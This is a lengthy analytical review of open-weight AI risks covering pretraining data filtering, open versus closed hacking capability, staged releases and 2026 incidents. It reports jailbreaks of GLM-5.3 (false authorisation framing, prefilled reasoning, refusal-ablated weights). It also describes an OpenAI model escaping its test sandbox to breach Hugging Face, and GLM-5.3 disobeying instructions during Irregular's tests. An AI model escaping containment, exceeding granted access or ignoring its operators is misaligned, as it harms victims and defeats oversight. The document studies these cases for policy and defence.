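Here *h*_*θ* are the activations of the model being trained and *h*₀ are those of the original. The first part pushes the activations on text to be forgotten, *x*_f, towards a fixed random direction *u*, scaled by *c*. The second part, weighted by *α*, keeps the activations on ordinary text, *x*_r, close to the original model's. If training succeeds, the model processes a question about pathogens as noise but still processes a recipe normally.

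RMU can score impressively before an attack, but most of what the model learned in pretraining seems to remain, and fine-tuning can make it usable again, as it did in the tests of TAR.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They mainly filtered by hiding individual medical words and phrases while keeping the rest of each document. At the largest size, a model trained this way needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as the RMU model to recover medical knowledge. A model trained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage for filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found.

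Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine, and tested whether developers can do more than filter. Their method, DETER, trains a model normally on filtered text, but every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion weights. "Added error" is the increase over an unfiltered model, and the last column gives the amount of medical text needed to match the unfiltered model's error on medical articles.

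| Method | Added error on medical questions | Added error on biology questions | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU looked the most thorough before fine-tuning, but it added little resistance beyond what filtering gave. DETER did much better, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times here.

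But all these amounts are tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and even DETER's 2.09 million is only 0.01% of the text the model was trained on. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is probably so much higher partly because the test was different. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer hard questions. A claim that filtering resists some number of tokens therefore means little unless we know which test was used.

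### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Safety pretraining removes some harmful documents and changes others. A developer can rewrite a harmful page in a safer context, for example by turning a post that promotes a dangerous drug into an explanation of its risks. The developer can also keep harmful text but tag it as harmful, so the model learns to recognise such text without treating it as normal. The best-known example of safety pretraining is SafeLM, a family of small models introduced in *Safety Pretraining* (2025).

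The tags work with SafeBeam, a text-generation method that steers the model away from harmful continuations. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, because people who download the weights can generate text however they like. *Beyond Safe Data* instead adds tags and short safety reflections throughout the training text, so that the model learns to check itself as it writes.

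SafeLM also resists tampering less well than the biology-filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions of SafeLM were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered ones, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found SafeLM vulnerable to attacks that need no training.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when a harmful ability depends on specific facts. Growing a dangerous virus requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a model can't infer them from general text. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. Removing toxic text may even make toxicity harder for the model to recognise. If this explanation is right, filtering suits some technical subjects but is a poor way to make a model polite or unwilling to help with harassment.

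### What developers filter in practice

Many developers say they filter dangerous material, but they rarely say how. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects that it had built for GPT-4o. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. Halving a dataset removes few facts completely, because important findings usually appear in more than one paper.

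Casper and colleagues count gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored higher than experts on one of OpenAI's biology tests. But OpenAI didn't release an unfiltered version for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the result would have been without filtering. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had said about their filters and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked.

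Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this kind of filter in 2026. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations on them, but about as good on other proteins. The filter had a larger effect on larger models.

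Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the data is easy to get. These tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm, but they suggest that filtering alone is a weak safeguard for this kind of model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers or governments may also need to control access to the most dangerous data or to the models.

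### Does filtering get weaker as models improve?

A very capable model might learn the removed knowledge from a few leftover examples, or infer it from harmless text. GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases quoted in the English web pages it was trained on. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge in the same way from filtered data.

Experiments so far suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford found that filtering training text by word and phrase had a larger effect on bigger models. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

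Evidence is mixed on whether models can infer the missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, their models mostly got worse at those families, which suggests that the models couldn't fill the gap from what they learned about other viruses. But fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins made it better at predicting mutations in viral proteins, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. Some of the missing skill was evidently general knowledge about proteins.

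It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

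The bigger uncertainty is whether filtering works as well on much larger models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. It has more than 70 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on over 40 times as much text. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again once models can learn from a handful of examples.

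Testing this properly would mean training a leading model twice, with and without the filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes even ordinary experiments of this kind as expensive, error-prone and slow. A developer may not discover a mistake in its filter until the end of a long training run, when the only thorough fix is to start again.

### Separating hacking from programming

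Dangerous knowledge is relatively easy to leave out in biology because much of it is specialised. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate from what programmers need for useful work. A programmer who fixes a flaw like Heartbleed has to understand what happens when software accepts a false message length without checking it, and an attacker uses the same understanding to exploit the flaw. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, notes that strong coding ability may let a model automate cybersecurity tasks for attack or defence.

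A model that can write software, read error messages and test its own work may be able to find an attack even if its developer removed malware code and guides to breaking into systems from its training data. Removing enough programming text to prevent this would ruin the model for most of its users and hurt defenders who rely on open-weight models, as Hugging Face did.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a possible way around this, which is to train a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a separate group of weights that the developer can remove before release. The developer could publish the reduced model and offer the complete one only to trusted users through a hosted service. This still requires that the dangerous skill can be separated from the model's other abilities, which is doubtful for hacking. Rathi and Radford agree that filtering is hard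 to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but consider it safer than relying on safeguards added after training.

### The cost to legitimate biology

Filtering can also remove knowledge that honest users need. Published examples from the *Deep Ignorance* word list include "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "viral evolution", which appear in much harmless research. Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's table made the model worse at biology, although they targeted only medicine. A vaccine researcher could end up with a model that writes code well but makes mistakes about influenza research.

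More precise filters can reduce this damage. Rathi and Radford found that hiding words and phrases harmed a model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, when both methods weakened its medical knowledge equally. Hiding words and phrases also left the model easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, a model filtered this way refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other requests. The model trained without whole medical documents had trouble distinguishing medical questions from other requests.

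Researchers who need the missing knowledge can also put it back. A hospital or university can include the relevant papers in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them, for the same modest price an attacker would pay. Filtering is more acceptable to legitimate users only because it is fairly easy to undo.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects on political grounds that the methods that remove bioweapons research can also remove any other information that a developer or government doesn't want people to have. Users can tell from a refusal that something is off limits, while a model that has never read about an event may give a vague or wrong answer. Developers could answer part of this objection by publishing which subjects they filter and how much text they remove, without publishing the dangerous documents. Outsiders could then test the model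 for gaps that the developer hadn't disclosed.

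## What has followed the release of highly capable open-weight models?

Open-weight models can now build attacks on widely used software about as well as the best closed models of April 2026. Researchers have measured this ability fairly well, but there is much less evidence of anyone using it to cause serious harm. A lot of the public argument is about forecasts.

Closed models still lead overall. In October 2026 the top eight models on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, and open models trailed by a few months, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The most detailed recent tests cover hacking, and their results don't apply to other dangerous subjects, such as biology.

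### A gap of four to seven months

In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking. For each open model, it found closed models that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. The gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. The easiest suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

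The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
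| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside the headline range of four to seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new. The range therefore describes only the best open model at the time.

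A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February, but in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the biggest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also has only a few ranges, so it trusts those results less than the results from the short tasks. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

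Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

AISI cares about the gap between closed and open-weight models because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can offer it to defenders first and watch for misuse.

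### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. In the meantime, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. They switched off the external filters on the US models used for comparison to measure what each model could do at its best.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading US models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

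On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

One success in ten attempts shows that the model can succeed, but its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

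The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 catches up with April's best model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights after a two-week delay for safety work. The model has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

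In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the newest closed model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws in code, but clearly worse at exploiting them. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 for vetted organisations. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

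Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with an older model, Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of other models at exploiting software flaws when Anthropic announced it in April. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could run its own code on the target for 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard had done this, for two flaws and with the help of proprietary software.

On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published Anthropic's tests of the new model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises the figures. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference is too small to separate the two models. If the attempts were independent, the typical random variation in the difference would be

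√(410 × 0.122 × 0.878 + 410 × 0.137 × 0.863) ≈ 9.6 successes

and the actual difference was 6.

Anthropic also tested models on 100 tasks chosen at random from a private test based on flaws in open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, which is only about two months older than GLM-5.3, never did.

In a third test, which was closer to real use, an expert worked with GLM-5.3 for a day but spent less than an hour of attention on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

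### How easily GLM-5.3's safeguards gave way

Fasano and colleagues then tried to get GLM-5.3 to help with simulated attacks it should have refused. A prompt that falsely presented the attack as an authorised exercise worked 64% of the time. When they wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, it complied 92% of the time, and a copy with its refusals edited out complied every time. Other people had published such copies within days of the release.

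The edit cut the model's refusal rate on one public set of harmful requests from over 90% to about 3%, and hardly affected its abilities. Anthropic's first attempt at the edit used about $4,400 of computing time. Removing the refusals of older models in 2023 cost only 20 cents, but a criminal group could easily afford the higher amount.

The simulation didn't run any of the code, so these tests measured whether the model would help with attacks, not whether the attacks would have worked. Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as lacking "meaningful safeguards" is a little strong, because a model that refuses more than 90% of plainly harmful requests will put off some careless users. But it won't stop someone who lies to it or downloads an edited copy.

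None of the same techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of that difference comes from hosting, since an outsider can't edit the weights of a hosted model. The quality of the two companies' refusal training therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

### How far to trust a competitor

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers or governments see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. It also chose which tests to run and publish. OpenAI has a similar commercial interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement.

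Government tests support Anthropic's main finding about capability. On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading US models. That fits Anthropic's results, since GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30 that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

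Work by the research group Epoch AI also supports the browser result. The group used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The exact bypass rates come mainly from Anthropic's own work, though the British and American institutes had a similar experience with Kimi K3.

This answers AISI's open question from July, at least for building exploits. An open-weight model repeated April's jump about four months later.

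### What Irregular's tests add

The security firm Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. The first closed model to complete such attacks was GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

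Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code memorised from training had helped the model. This sometimes happened even after Irregular had told the model not to reproduce code from memory.

This makes some bug-finding scores less impressive. A model that remembers the original code can notice that a line has changed, but that won't help it find a mistake that was there from the beginning. Closed models do this too, so the problem affects absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models. Memory of the original code can't explain the previously unknown browser flaws that Anthropic reported.

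GLM-5.3's disobedience is a separate worry, and it affects defenders too. A company that gives the model access to its network needs it to stay within the company's limits. Irregular recommends testing whether such a model does this before giving it more freedom.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal systems. An AI-based monitoring system raised the alarm.

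The company then had to work out what the intruder had done. It wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys, and first tried leading closed models through their APIs. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours rather than days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

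At that point Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. It was one of OpenAI's, and no human had directed the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how the model broke out of its sandbox during a test of its hacking skills, exploited a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to run code on Hugging Face's systems.

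*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the timeline from Hugging Face's later technical report. The first recovered action was on July 9. The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13. The log contains 17,613 actions. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's account was much shorter. Outsiders therefore know far more about what happened at Hugging Face than about what went wrong at OpenAI.

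Supporters of open models have a good case here. A closed company's model carried out the attack, closed companies' filters hindered the investigation, and the investigators succeeded with an open-weight model. Hugging Face draws a narrower lesson, advising companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

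Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and loosening the filters for them. Hugging Face would then have got its analysis, but only by sending a log full of live credentials to another company during a break-in. To keep the log in-house, it needed a model running on its own machines.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can also use these models to look for flaws in their own software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old.

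Closed models have done this on a larger scale. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Restricting access gave defenders a head start. Anyone can use GLM-5.3 to search for flaws, including small projects that would not have been invited into a closed programme, but attackers can start on the same day as defenders.

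Hugging Face argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, because otherwise a few rich organisations would have the best tools to themselves. Open models do narrow the gap in access, but whether defenders gain an advantage also depends on how fast they can act on what they find. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while maintainers have to fix every flaw and then wait for users to install the updates. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could turn one publicly known flaw into a working exploit for $20.40, so it has become more dangerous for users to leave published fixes uninstalled.

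### Has GLM-5.3 caused serious harm?

On October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that little had changed. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made people afraid of Mythos Preview, yet there was little public evidence of new harm. No serious attack had been publicly tied to it. He also suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no new kind of danger.

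Lambert was responding to warnings from the podcast host Rob Wiblin and from Anthropic. In April Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Anthropic had warned that the effects of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert treats warnings like these as predictions that events can prove wrong. It is reasonable to test them this way, but neither gave a date or an amount of damage, so it is hard to say when they would have been proved wrong.

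He also pointed out that most publicly known AI-assisted attacks have been linked to closed models. However, misuse of closed models is much easier to see. Anthropic has used its records to publish detailed reports on criminals and spies who misused Claude, but nobody keeps such records when someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine.

Victims can't easily fill this gap, because they may see an attacker's commands and malware but usually can't tell which model wrote them. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and still couldn't tell at first whether they came from a hosted or an open-weight model. Closed models would therefore dominate the public record even if criminals preferred open ones.

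How much the silence proves depends on how often investigators can name the model. Suppose they manage it, and say so publicly, in 5% of serious attacks. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 20 such attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 100 attacks, the chance falls below 1%. On that assumption, the lack of public cases is good evidence against a huge wave of attacks but weak evidence against a few dozen. The strongest part of Lambert's argument is that victims would notice a huge wave whatever model was behind it.

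A month is also a short time, and Epoch AI's Firefox exploit shows why a new ability may take a while to do damage. The attacker still has to set up a website, get people to visit it in the right browser and find a use for the stolen files. Lambert uses the example to argue that several things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt, but each step is also a reason to expect a delay before any harm.

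His claim about an accidental release of Mythos is weaker. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found thousands of flaws this way. If Anthropic had lost control of Mythos's weights in April, attackers would have had the same tool while those flaws were still unknown, so a quiet September isn't evidence of what would have happened.

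### Black October

People began to call October "Black October" because so many critical vulnerabilities became public that month, including the PHP flaws and others in the code-hosting platform GitLab. On October 29 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency response teams were under strain.

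In a podcast on October 25, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert had already discussed whether he had been wrong. Five days later he wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and instead described it as an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software. He still thought people were good at muddling through.

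Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, gave a similar account of October but was more worried about the future, and thought defenders were "playing on borrowed time". He wrote that security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, so there hadn't been major damage. In the case that scared him most, testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack through flaws in other companies' software.

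October's vulnerability reports are strong evidence that people are finding serious flaws faster than before, but much weaker evidence about the role of open-weight models. The reports often leave out which model, if any, helped to find a flaw. Closed models can find such flaws too, and more people were looking. The Binance theft would be a serious harm, but a theft alone doesn't reveal what tools the thieves used, and, as Lambert notes, hackers were stealing large sums from cryptocurrency companies long before GLM-5.3.

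### What people expect next

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects private use of open models to change organised cybercrime. Criminals could manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision. They have already tried this with closed models, but the developers could see them doing it. GLM-5.3 is considerably better at building exploits than GLM-5.2, the model Saxe was writing about.

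*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that criminals will use open models and may cause billions of dollars in damage. It argues that society can bear this and respond as the damage appears, because hacking already happens every day. On this view, governments need to act in advance only against dangers that would give no warning, such as an AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

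That argument holds only if the people who suffer the early damage can bear it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that have spent little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them. AI makes attacks cheaper, so these organisations become worth attacking. The paper forecasts that attacks on them will rise dramatically and that most will invest in defence only after suffering substantial damage. Large technology companies can hire people to work through a month like October, but a small firm with no security staff may not find out how the attacker got in, let alone which model helped.

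## What can developers, model hubs and governments do about a release?

Developers can do the most, but only before they publish the weights. After that, nobody can recall the model, but model hubs can make dangerous copies harder to find, software maintainers can fix the software flaws a model might exploit, and governments can penalise companies in their jurisdiction.

### Before release: limits, tests and records

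A developer can decide which abilities would stop it from publishing a model's weights. It should set this limit early, because by launch day it will have paid to build the model and will have customers waiting. It can then test a version modified to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and check whether that version's abilities exceed the limit. If they do, the developer can offer the model only as a hosted service or publish a weaker one.

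Dangerous abilities can also emerge late in training. In the model card for GLM-5.3, the document that describes the model on its download page, Z.ai reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the final stages of training. Z.ai had started from the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, so it could not filter the original training data without starting again. A developer that tests only the finished model may discover such abilities too late to use its best options for dealing with them.

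The developer can also publish its evaluation results. GLM-5.3's card gives results on 16 benchmarks, with details such as time limits and software versions. Blanco praises this because it lets outsiders repeat or dispute the results. But the card omits the results of Z.ai's safety evaluation and gives no capability threshold above which the company would have kept the weights private. It shows how well the model hacks, but not how often it refuses requests or how it behaves after fine-tuning.

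Z.ai could have fixed that by adding a few pages, but the methods themselves are harder to fix. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, staging releases, and tracing models after release. The list leaves out guard models and other tools that users can trivially disable.

Filtering has some of the best results so far, but Casper and colleagues still don't know how well it works across languages. They describe the field as young, and developers have no proven procedure to follow in any of the five areas.

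### How Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, selected users get access first and the developer publishes the weights later. Until then, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, change the safeguards or cancel the release.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, a small group of launch partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has written a risk framework with Z.ai, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

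Reports differ on how closed the model was during those two weeks. On August 18, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described a limited release to trusted partners. The same day, Blanco described a model already available through an API, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month. Ordinary customers probably got a restricted version and partners got a fuller one, which would fit the tiered rollout described in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

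The outside testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai also opened a public register of the flaws it and its partners had found in other people's software. When Blanco read it on August 18, only 53 of its 2,436 findings were public. The details of the other 2,383 were still secret, under embargo.

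The security company Clouditera had submitted 1,364 of the findings, and a Tsinghua laboratory 325. Blanco therefore attributes the total to an organised disclosure programme rather than a model working alone. The register already had more than 2,400 entries on the day of the announcement, so most of this work came before the two-week delay.

Z.ai said it had added three protections: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights. The screening, the monitoring and the rule about verified users stayed on Z.ai's servers. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

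Z.ai announced on August 28 that the model was available to download, though Blanco dates the files to August 25. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability. It is hard to tell what the evaluation changed in the model. One user complained in a discussion titled *More refusals than 5.2* that the new model refused too many requests, but Z.ai may have trained it to refuse more before the announcement. A month later, Anthropic got past the safeguards in most of its attempts.

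Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that allows almost any use. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same, but it requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model as a service. This affects a handful of cloud companies, which are among the least likely to use the model for crime.

It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released under the plain MIT licence. Flash has 321 billion weights and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, though some accounts mistakenly give the smaller figure for GLM-5.3. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times.

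### What can two weeks buy?

A delay helps defenders if they can repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Suppose maintainers fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. After two weeks they have fixed

1 − 0.5^(14/30) ≈ 28%

and after four months about 94%. Real repairs are less regular, and users still have to install them, but two weeks is clearly short for this purpose. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

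Releasing the weights also weakens any embargo that is still running, because an attacker can use the same model to search the same code for flaws. Some maintainers had lost faith in embargoes even before GLM-5.3. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw that a language model had helped to find. Coopersmith says other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seem to agree. If they are right, many of the 2,383 secret flaws became much easier for attackers to find on August 28.

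Two weeks is more useful for testing the model. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in the 11 days between its launch and the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on September 17, almost three weeks after publication and too late to influence the release.

Testing can affect a release only if a bad result would stop it. Z.ai promised a release date at the start and kept to it, and its model card doesn't mention any finding that would have led it to cancel. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their restrictions permanent, and organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

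Z.ai replies that restrictions like these leave advanced defensive tools in the hands of a few closed companies, and it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have them too. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the model eventually, but it doesn't explain why two weeks was long enough, especially since Z.ai could have offered those teams hosted access for longer.

### Preparing for copies that nobody can remove

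To help software maintainers use the model too, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and promised to audit selected open-source projects.

But someone has to check the results. Blanco points to a search described in the paper that introduced CyberGym. The search produced 759 crashes in patched software, and manual review found nine new, distinct vulnerabilities among them, or about one for every 84 crashes. If each crash took an hour to check, a reviewer would need about two working weeks to find each vulnerability. A project that gets a free scanner but no extra staff may receive more reports without fixing more flaws.

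Other dangers need different defences. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. This check works whichever model the customer used, even if someone has removed its safeguards.

### What a model hub can control

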